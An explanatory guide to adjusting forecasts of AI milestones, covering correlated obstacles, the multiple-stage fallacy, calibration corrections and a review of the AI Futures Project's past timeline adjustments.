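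One advance can remove more than one obstacle. A method that learned from far fewer examples might also need much less computing power, so a shortage of chips would no longer hold the milestone back. In that case the forecaster shouldn't apply the stretch of 1.14 in the worlds with a new method.

The most important link is probably between a slow trend and a missing method, because the missing method could be causing the slow trend. Suppose the milestone has a 10% chance of needing a new method in runs where the baseline wait is under three years, and a 50% chance in the others. The average stays at 30%.

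| Years from today | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors independent | 1.8 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| Fast progress makes the law more likely | 1.9 | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| The law also reduces investment | 1.8 | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| A new method also removes the computing obstacle | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| A slow trend makes a new method more likely to be necessary | 1.6 | 4.1 | 13.5 |

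In the last row, the 90th percentile is almost two years later than with independent factors, but the median is about four months earlier. This is because the obstacles tend to occur together in the same scenarios, leaving fewer in the rest. A forecaster who looked only at the median would conclude that correlation brings the milestone slightly closer, and would miss the greater risk of a long delay.

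Timing creates a similar link, because a delay for any reason pushes the remaining work into later years, when computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast more certain, one of the group's forecasters expected that it would, but said they might become less confident if the milestone began to look further away. A simulation can include the slowdown by stretching only the part of each wait that falls after growth slows.

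### Be careful when multiplying many conditions

Some forecasters list everything that must happen by a deadline and multiply the probabilities, instead of adjusting dates. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this for a very demanding milestone, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, then repeated the exercise for 2100.

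| Step | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | not applicable |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 90% |
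| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to stop | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The 0.4% is low largely because of the milestone's wording. A forecaster interested only in software might set the steps on running cost, robots and production to 100%, which raises the result to 9%. The paper's 0.4% is therefore not an argument against the early arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, since that milestone doesn't require robots.

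Multiplying is correct if every estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky called misuse of this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his three complaints. People use each step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given the earlier successes, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

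Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than the forecaster thought, and probably has a better than even chance at the sixth.

Kaufman defends the method, although Yudkowsky's second example of the fallacy was Kaufman's own forecast of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman says he did use conditional probabilities and could see no other plausible route. He concedes that it is hard to fully imagine how much several surprising successes should change one's mind. In his first version, the "other" reasons for failure also added up to a 75% chance of failing. But he thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, and he notes that businesses get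 fairly good results when they estimate how many customers will complete each step of a process. Two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. However, a business can check its estimates against thousands of earlier customers, and nobody can do that for transformative AI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They say their estimates are conditional, and that some differ greatly from their unconditional views. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to transformative AI builds chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, and faces a higher risk of war and regulation. They also think their steps are general enough to cover every route. They admit to one opinionated claim, that the AI will almost certainly run on semiconductor chips, and defend it at length. They cite the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method doesn't always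 produce a tiny number.

That last point is fair, but it shows only that the method can give a high answer when the estimates for the steps are high. The 2043 result still depends heavily on how cautious the estimates are overall. Moving each of the ten estimates halfway to 100% raises the total from 0.4% to 12%.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* whom the authors address as Paul made a different objection. He argued that most of the obstacles make the milestone harder to reach but not impossible, so a forecaster should add up their effects. As an analogy, he used the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its average. The answer is 50%, but someone who required each quantity to be above its own average would get 1 in 32, or about 3%. The authors replied that they had estimated the chance that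 a war would delay the milestone beyond 2043, not the chance of a war. Paul answered that this figure is just how much thinking about war lowers the forecast, and that the list should then also include considerations that raise it.

The worked example helps to settle part of this dispute. After the stretch for slower computing, the chance of arrival within five years is 70.6%. Multiplying by 70% for "no new method" and 75% for "no law" gives 37%. The correct mixture gives 56%, because the milestone often arrives within five years despite an obstacle. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each factor is the chance that an obstacle doesn't push the arrival past the deadline:

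70.6% × 83.9% × 95.2% = 56.4%

The paper is therefore right that its method can work. But few people could guess the 83.9% directly, since it depends on how much time remains before the deadline. It is easier to estimate how long an obstacle would last and use the simulation to calculate how often it matters. The paper itself advises readers who expect the milestone within five or ten years to cut the chances of derailment substantially.

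The authors thought the biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself. They argue that steam engines, electricity and computers all helped produce more of themselves without causing explosive growth, and that research is limited by money rather than intelligence. METR's estimate that Anthropic now advances about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is evidence against their view on software. It is much weaker evidence about robots and chip factories, which take time to build however good the software is.

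The opposite mistake makes an event look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a forecaster who lists many routes to an outcome and adds their probabilities. Six routes with a 20% chance each would add up to an impossible 120%. If the routes are independent, the first-arrival formula for competing laboratories gives 74%. People seldom add the probabilities explicitly. More often they say there are many ways for something to happen and leave the reader to imagine a high probability.

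### Decide between one model and adjustments by hand

An integrated model can calculate many of these interactions automatically, but somebody still has to choose its inputs. That choice was central to a dispute in 2025, when titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticised the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder".

One version of the model began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The published explanation described a curve fitted to past scores, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation used ranges the forecasters chose themselves. Eli Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Nikola Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal objected that readers would think the fitted curve had produced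 the forecast, when it had no direct effect on the simulation.

Lifland replied that he strongly favours making intuitive adjustments to quantitative estimates. He also saw no sense in trusting the curve blindly. When titotal let the data determine its upper limit, the curve levelled off at a score of about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions score 1. But Lifland agreed that the explanation should have made the adjustments clearer, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland later accepted that setting so many inputs by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecast.

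Lifland was right not to use a curve he knew to be wrong, but an adjustment that readers can't see makes a personal judgement look like a measurement. Publishing the result before and after the adjustment, with the reason for the difference, solves this.

titotal's broader complaint was that the model was too complicated for the evidence. METR's chart then had 11 data points, while titotal counted at least nine parameters in the simpler version of the model. One assumption could also overwhelm the data. In some runs each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds*, a factor of 60 billion, and the median date moved only to 2035. A forecaster can use the same kind of test on any model, by giving it an absurd input and seeing whether the output becomes absurd too.

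titotal also ran the model backwards and calculated that it implied AI progress was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was between 3% and 30%. Nobody could have found this inconsistency in a note saying "one year earlier because AI helps with research". Explicit models make errors easier to find, which is a good reason to build them even when their dates aren't very reliable.

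titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theoretical or empirical support. The AI Futures Project answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compared its work to war games, which can prepare an army for a conflict without predicting its course. This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it doesn't justify much confidence in a particular year.

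The two approaches work best together. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead adjusted individual simulation runs instead of moving the final median. He thought the model left out AI's help with designing and producing chips, which could shorten the time from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. So he capped that time in each run at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, chosen at random. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of the runs. The caps affect only slow runs and the minimum only fast ones, whereas adding or subtracting a fixed number of months would have changed every run.

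A forecaster who can't rerun somebody else's model can do something similar by fitting a curve to its published percentiles and using that curve in step 1 of the recipe. Double counting is still a risk. Halstead could add chip design because he knew the model left it out, but the model already calculates a speed-up from automated coding, so adding that again would count it twice.

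## Correct for overconfidence

A simulation can combine a forecaster's estimates correctly and still give too narrow a range, because the estimates themselves may be overconfident. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Few people are calibrated without practice, and the right correction depends on how their estimates are miscalibrated.

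### Separate a wrong median from a narrow range

Moore and Healy (2008) pointed out in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different faults. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people, and overprecision is being too sure that your answer is right. These faults don't always go together. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but wrongly believed they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they did the opposite.

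A lab that promises a system for 2027 and delivers it in 2029 has overestimated itself, so its median was too early. A forecaster with good medians whose 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time is overprecise, meaning the ranges are too narrow. But ranges of the right width can also contain the truth only 60% of the time, if the medians are wrong by one standard deviation. In the running example, that would mean forecasting a median wait of three years when the right median was about 15 months. The table compares the two forecasters.

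| | Range too narrow | Median too late |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 80% range | 60% | 60% |
| Outcomes earlier than the range | 20% | 39% |
| Outcomes later than the range | 20% | 1% |
| Outcomes earlier than the median | 50% | 84% |
| Outcomes inside the range after widening it by a factor of 1.52 | 80% | 83% |
| Outcomes earlier than the median after widening | 50% | 84% |

Widening the ranges brings both forecasters back to about 80% coverage, but it doesn't fix the second forecaster's median. The milestone still arrives before the median date five times out of six, when it should do so only half the time. That forecaster needs to multiply the remaining time by a number below 1. A forecaster can tell which correction to use by checking whether the misses fall on both sides of the range or mostly on one.

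### Widen the spread of remaining time

People's ranges are usually much too narrow. Moore and Healy summarise earlier experiments in which 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. People who know the subject also make this mistake. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from American finance executives, whose 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that the size of the error depended heavily on how they asked the question.

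To widen a forecast, a forecaster can use

new wait = median wait × (old wait ÷ median wait)^*k*

where *k* is the number of times wider the range should be on a logarithmic scale. If past medians were about right, the share of outcomes that fell inside past 80% ranges gives *k*. Here is the effect on the running example:

| Past outcomes inside 80% ranges | *k* | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
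|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | start of 2028 | start of 2030 | start of 2036 |
| 70% | 1.24 | October 2027 | start of 2030 | September 2038 |
| 60% | 1.52 | July 2027 | start of 2030 | start of 2043 |
| 50% | 1.90 | May 2027 | start of 2030 | 2051 |

A forecaster who scored as badly as the finance executives would need a *k* of 2.7, but stock returns are unusually hard to predict, so that figure should not be used for AI. A forecaster's own record is a better basis for *k* if it is long enough. A calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer out of five answers inside their 80% ranges, so that result is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The chance of getting 12 or fewer out of 20 is only 3%.

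### Compare the planning fallacy with the AI record

Studies of personal projects suggest that a forecaster should also move the median later. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as it could, their estimates averaged only 49 days. In a later study, the same researchers asked students for dates by which they were 50% and 99% sure of finishing a project. Only 13% finished by the first date and 45% by the second, so the students' medians were too early and their ranges too narrow.

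Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, he scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The table combines his results with the institute's.

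| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 33% or 53% by around the end of 2025, depending on the source |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3. Todd: 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
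| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was a clear miss. Only 23% of the expert panel expected AI to solve the benchmark by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*.

The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. The 33% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, where a reader points out the small number of problems in a comment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the median expert's 14% amounts to about two. The problems also change over time, which may explain why Todd gives a higher score.

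The time-horizon forecasts may still prove close. The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a model with twice that horizon less than three weeks later. The record was then within the range of the three groups' medians for December, with more than seven months to go. If growth continued at the recent rate, the record would end up well above all three medians.

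Three of Todd's five formal forecasts are inside his ranges or on course to be, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Both mistakes put his median in the wrong place, which a wider range would not have corrected.

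Other forecasters did better in a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Their forecasts for RE-Bench were also about right, but their median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters as a group therefore sometimes underestimated progress but seldom overestimated it.

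The planning fallacy fits this record. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, but not how long other people's will. According to Todd, the only group that was mostly too optimistic about AI was the leaders of AI companies, who were forecasting their own work. He thinks it would have worked pretty well to assume that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months. Multiplying the wait by up to three makes sense for a laboratory's own target date, but the record doesn't support doing the same to an outsider's trend line.

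### Ask how far the record applies to distant milestones

AI progress on FrontierMath was much faster than Todd expected, but there are several reasons not to move every other date earlier by the same proportion. In August 2025, he expected a score of 97% in 2030, up to 64 months away. AI systems reached 94% after 13 months, about a fifth of that time. The panel's median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Cutting that wait to a fifth would move the date to 2031.

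The misses weren't independent. Much of the benchmark progress, and probably some of the revenue, came from the faster trend continuing after 2024. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would have missed on most of these questions, so the record contains far fewer independent tests than questions.

Benchmarks also measure work that a program can check, and forecasts of other work may instead expect progress too soon. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of task that AI can complete in real research by more than a hundredfold. He also disputes a chart in which Todd estimated that the best systems could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Naam is right, Todd underestimated progress on tests but overestimated how much real work AI can do. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

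Mathematics shows how large the gap between fields might be. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November, and that independent mathematicians have since confirmed his proof with several proof-checking programs. It adds that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that AI might still struggle to plan a wedding.

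There is, however, a separate reason to doubt the panel's distant dates. The median expert forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which implies that each later doubling would take roughly three years. The experts gave a length in the first case and a date in the second, so the answers needn't match exactly, but it is hard to see why growth should slow so much just after the survey. The panel may have been more conservative about distant dates than near ones. A forecaster can check for this by answering both questions themselves.

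### Pull probabilities towards a base rate

A forecaster can also correct the probability of arrival by a given deadline. The usual way is to work in *log-odds*, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which are zero for a probability of 50% and grow without limit as it nears 100%. Then

new log-odds = base log-odds + *c* × (old log-odds − base log-odds)

where the base is what the forecaster would say without the model, perhaps from similar past cases, and *c* is the share of the difference to keep. If the base is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the formula just multiplies the old log-odds by *c*.

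In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead used his judgement to correct for overconfidence. With his inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He felt this was too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

| Deadline | Model | Log-odds | Halstead | Log-odds | Share kept |
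|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| January 2035 | 90% | 2.20 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.63 |

The shares may differ because Halstead chose round numbers. He took about ten points off each probability, and ten points are a larger part of the log-odds near 50% than near 90%. "Nearly 90%" is also vague. If the model's figure was 88%, the second share is 0.70.

But the shares shouldn't be equal anyway, because the base rate depends on the deadline. Someone who knows little about the Automated Coder should still give it a better chance by 2035 than by 2030. Keeping 0.48 of the log-odds at both dates would pull both figures equally strongly towards 50%, cutting the 2035 figure to 74%. Halstead's figures make more sense as a mixture, in which the model has one chance in five of being badly wrong. Giving the model 80% of the weight, and the other 20% to a slower forecast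 of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, produces exactly his figures.

Halstead's correction widened the range and also moved the median later. If lognormal curves describe the forecast before and after, the spread grew by about 30% and the median moved from June to late November 2028. His published median was January 2029, so the curve fits fairly well. He had said that unknown problems should move the median later. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and an Automated Coder would normally come first. So moving the median later looks like a mistake so far, though widening the range may not be.

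A forecaster with dozens of resolved forecasts can estimate the correction instead of guessing it. The method, called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, fits a line to past results:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

If *b* is below 1, the old probabilities were too extreme. If *a* is above zero, events happened more often than the probabilities implied. The line corrects both faults. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses of AI forecasting bots, found that recalibration, limits on extreme probabilities and averaging were all worthwhile. Bots can answer hundreds of questions that resolve quickly, but someone forecasting AI milestones may have to fit the line to near-term questions that differ from the milestone questions.

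### Average forecasts that make different mistakes

In the same review, 86% of the winning bots from autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. Combining forecasts helps people too, partly because each person's range leaves out what other people believe. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and the other half came from disagreement between experts. A mixture of all their forecasts therefore has about twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast and is about 1.4 times as wide. An expert who used only their own range would need a *k* of about 1.4 to match that width.

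Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error they all share. Every group on the panel underestimated progress on FrontierMath, so a mixture of their forecasts would have underestimated it too. Averaging also helps less than it seems to when the forecasters read the same reports and talk to each other. Mother Jones describes the organisations that worry most about extreme AI risk as a small world, so five forecasts from that circle of an intelligence explosion in 2027 may be closer to one or two independent opinions. An economist's forecast, or one based on records of real work, probably adds more than a sixth forecast from the same circle.

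### Keep some weight on "very soon" and "much later"

Forecasters can be surprised by events they had almost ruled out. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was about 2035 just before Alpöge announced his, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, since people don't revise them every week, but even an up-to-date median is unlikely to have been 2026. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest error was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

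A forecaster can guard against overconfidence by reserving a small probability for each extreme. In the running example, suppose the forecaster gives 90% of the weight to the original curve, spreads 5% evenly over 2027, and puts 5% on dates more than 20 years away. The chance of arrival during 2027 rises from 10% to 14%, and the chance of a wait longer than 20 years rises from about 1% to 6%. The median stays at the start of 2030, while the 10th percentile moves from the start of 2028 to late October 2027 and the 90th from the start of 2036 to autumn 2038. The two 5% figures are guesses, but leaving them out would mean assuming that the original curve needs no correction, which is a much stronger claim.

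The AI Futures Project might have benefited from a wider range. If its August range was the right width, a speed-up as large as METR's November estimate implied had at most a 4% chance of happening. If the range should have been 1.5 times as wide, the chance was about 12%. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 75% confident that the range was too narrow, provided METR's estimate is right.

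But a surprise can also make people overreact. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the market price on P versus NP, another Millennium problem, being settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the rise an overreaction. After METR's report on Anthropic, he also worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it fails when AI takes longer. A forecast made for planning should therefore state the chances of very early and very late arrival, even if they hardly affect the median.

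### Decide whether unknown problems make the date later

Forecasters often add time for problems they can't name, because a model contains only the obstacles its author thought of, and real projects run into others. Hofstadter's law, a joke among programmers, is that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Lifland, for example, thought modelling training data properly would probably lengthen the AI Futures Project's timelines a little.

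Models leave out accelerants too. Besides AI's help with chip production, Halstead listed investment plans that had grown since the group last updated its inputs, and early evidence that AI was already as good as human experts at choosing research directions. A forecaster who adds time for unknown obstacles needs a reason to think unknown accelerants wouldn't cancel it out.

Whether surprises delay or speed up progress seems to depend on the kind of work. The forum user davidconrad writes that in civil engineering and consumer products, surprises were mostly obstacles. In computer chips and solar panels, they seem to have been evenly balanced or even mostly helpful. The difference may come from how many routes lead to success. A bridge has a fixed plan, so nearly every surprise adds work. Chip makers can try many ideas, drop those that fail and keep those that work better than expected. Frontier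 AI as a whole looks more like chip making, but one company's plan to finish a particular system by March looks more like building a bridge.

The correction also depends on what the baseline is made of. A list of planned steps leaves out unknown problems, so it needs extra time. A trend line already includes the surprises of the years it covers, good and bad, so adding time for ordinary surprises counts them twice. Halstead thought that AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment might delay the Automated Coder, but noted that both had already reduced the coding speed-up from which he was extrapolating. They would justify a later date only if they became a bigger obstacle than before.

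Uncertainty about the speed of progress makes the average wait longer, even if slowdowns are no more likely than speed-ups. If work expected to take three years is equally likely to go at half speed, at the expected speed or at double speed, it will take six years, three years or 18 months. The average is 3.5 years, but the median is still three, so this effect is not a reason to move the median later.

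It seems best to widen the range of a trend-based forecast without moving its median, unless similar forecasts have repeatedly missed in the same direction. A forecaster using someone else's baseline should first check whether it already includes extra time for unknown problems. If three people in turn each add 20% to be safe, the wait grows by 73%, and readers can't tell from the final date that all three were worried about the same thing.

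## Check past adjustments against what happened

To tell whether an adjustment helped, a forecaster needs the original forecast, the adjusted forecast, and the outcome. There are few outcomes for AI milestones, so the best large body of evidence comes from companies that forecast their own sales.

### Learn from sales forecasts

In many supply-chain companies, software forecasts the demand for each product, and a planner then changes some of the figures to allow for unusual events such as a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies to see whether these changes helped. The changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely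 to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

A later study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found less encouraging results. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones. But planners showed little sign of making good use of information the software lacked, and seemed to be reacting to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

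The advice to skip small adjustments probably applies to AI forecasts too. A small adjustment improves a forecast only slightly even when it is right, and it is often a reaction to noise. But enlarging an adjustment based on a vague worry won't make it more accurate, because the forecaster has learned nothing new. Planners probably make their largest adjustments when they know something definite, such as the loss of a big customer.

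The finding about direction is harder to apply to AI milestones. Planners hope for the higher figure, but an AI company that is raising money may hope for an early date, while somebody who fears a catastrophe may hope for a late one. Forecasters therefore have to work out which date they themselves favor.

The pooled study also found that a bias-correction procedure made the adjusted forecasts more accurate. A company can estimate that bias from thousands of past forecasts of the same kind, but someone forecasting AI milestones has no such record and has to rely on nearer-term questions and other people's forecasts.

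### Follow one group's adjustments

The AI Futures Project has the fullest public record of adjusted AI forecasts, because it publishes its models' dates, its forecasters' own dates and the reasons for the differences. The record is easy to misread. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the output of its new model, and that some had presented dates based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. In a forecast with a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median, so comparing an old most likely year with a new median makes the forecast look later even if nobody has changed their mind.

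The milestones also changed. The group's April 2025 model predicted when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a leading laboratory would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The Automated Coder, which replaced this milestone, is somewhat easier to reach. The table gives the main adjustments.

| Milestone, forecaster and date | Model's median | Adjusted median | Stated reason | How it looked later |
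|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, Lifland, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2030 | Unknown faults in the model, and other methods that gave later dates | Right to Lifland in December 2025, probably too late by November 2026 |
| Automated Coder, Lifland, December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown faults, and a possible shortage of training data | Too late: his median was mid-2030 by April 2026 |
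| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo, December 2025 | 2029 | 2030 | Caution, and an expected slowdown in the trend | Too late: his median was mid-2028 by April 2026 |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo, August 2026 | December 2027 | November 2027 | A comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario pointed slightly earlier | Probably the right direction |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo, December 2025 | 2030 | 2031 | The same as for his Automated Coder forecast that month | Too late: he expected it in 2027 by November 2026 |
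| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, Lifland, January 2026 | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | The model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy | Right direction, but much too small |

None of these milestones has arrived, so the last column only compares old forecasts with newer ones. Lifland's first adjustment shows how unstable such a judgment can be. In December 2025 he wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he was glad he had added time, because 2030 now looked more accurate than the old model's date. He based this on a new model, which put the superhuman coder in December 2031 when he gave it his median inputs. The most comparable run of the old model had given January 2027.

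The group broke down that five-year difference. About one year came from new estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, and two from a smaller effect of AI on research before it can automate coding. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The old model had unknown faults, as Lifland had suspected. It treated research as if it never got harder, and a bug exaggerated the early speed-up from AI.

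But METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, cast doubt on the largest of those items. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the original *AI 2027* scenario had forecast for five months later. So the faulty model may have given a better date than the corrected one. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a superhuman coder will almost certainly have arrived before December 2028, and Lifland's extra time will have made his forecast worse. If neither has arrived by 2030, he will have been right to add it. His reason for adding time has already held up, but it is too early to judge his date, so the two need separate scores.

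The December 2025 adjustments became outdated sooner. Lifland said he wanted to add less time than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He again added about a year and a half, but this was roughly a third of the remaining wait instead of two fifths. Three months later, his median was earlier than the unadjusted date he had started from.

Kokotajlo's extra year is harder to defend. He sensed that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and expected his next revision to shorten his timelines. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should usually make part of it immediately, but he added a year, partly out of caution. He also widened his range at both ends, giving a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026, and the wider range looks better now than the added year.

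Lifland moved his date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI earlier because the model left out specific processes, and that now looks like the right direction. But he also adjusted for another specific omission, a possible shortage of training data, and that helped move his Automated Coder date in the wrong direction. The record therefore doesn't show that specific reasons work better than general caution. It is also small, because two people who share a model and read the same news made all six adjustments.

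A longer record of forecasts suggests how wide the ranges should have been. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by November 2025. Kokotajlo's was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026. Both medians moved by several years within about a year, so an adjustment of 12 or 18 months is small compared with ordinary revisions, and a forecaster who makes one shouldn't expect to learn soon whether it helped.

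### Grade a scenario by its pace

Forecasters can also check a forecast before its milestone arrives by comparing actual progress with the progress it predicted by that point. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, allows this because it includes dozens of dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) rated the pace of progress on each measure relative to the prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace.

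The components varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, about four months later than predicted.

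Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. Forecasters can avoid this kind of dispute by saving the numbers behind a chart when they publish it.

The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. In July 2026, newer data raised the overall figure to about 75%.

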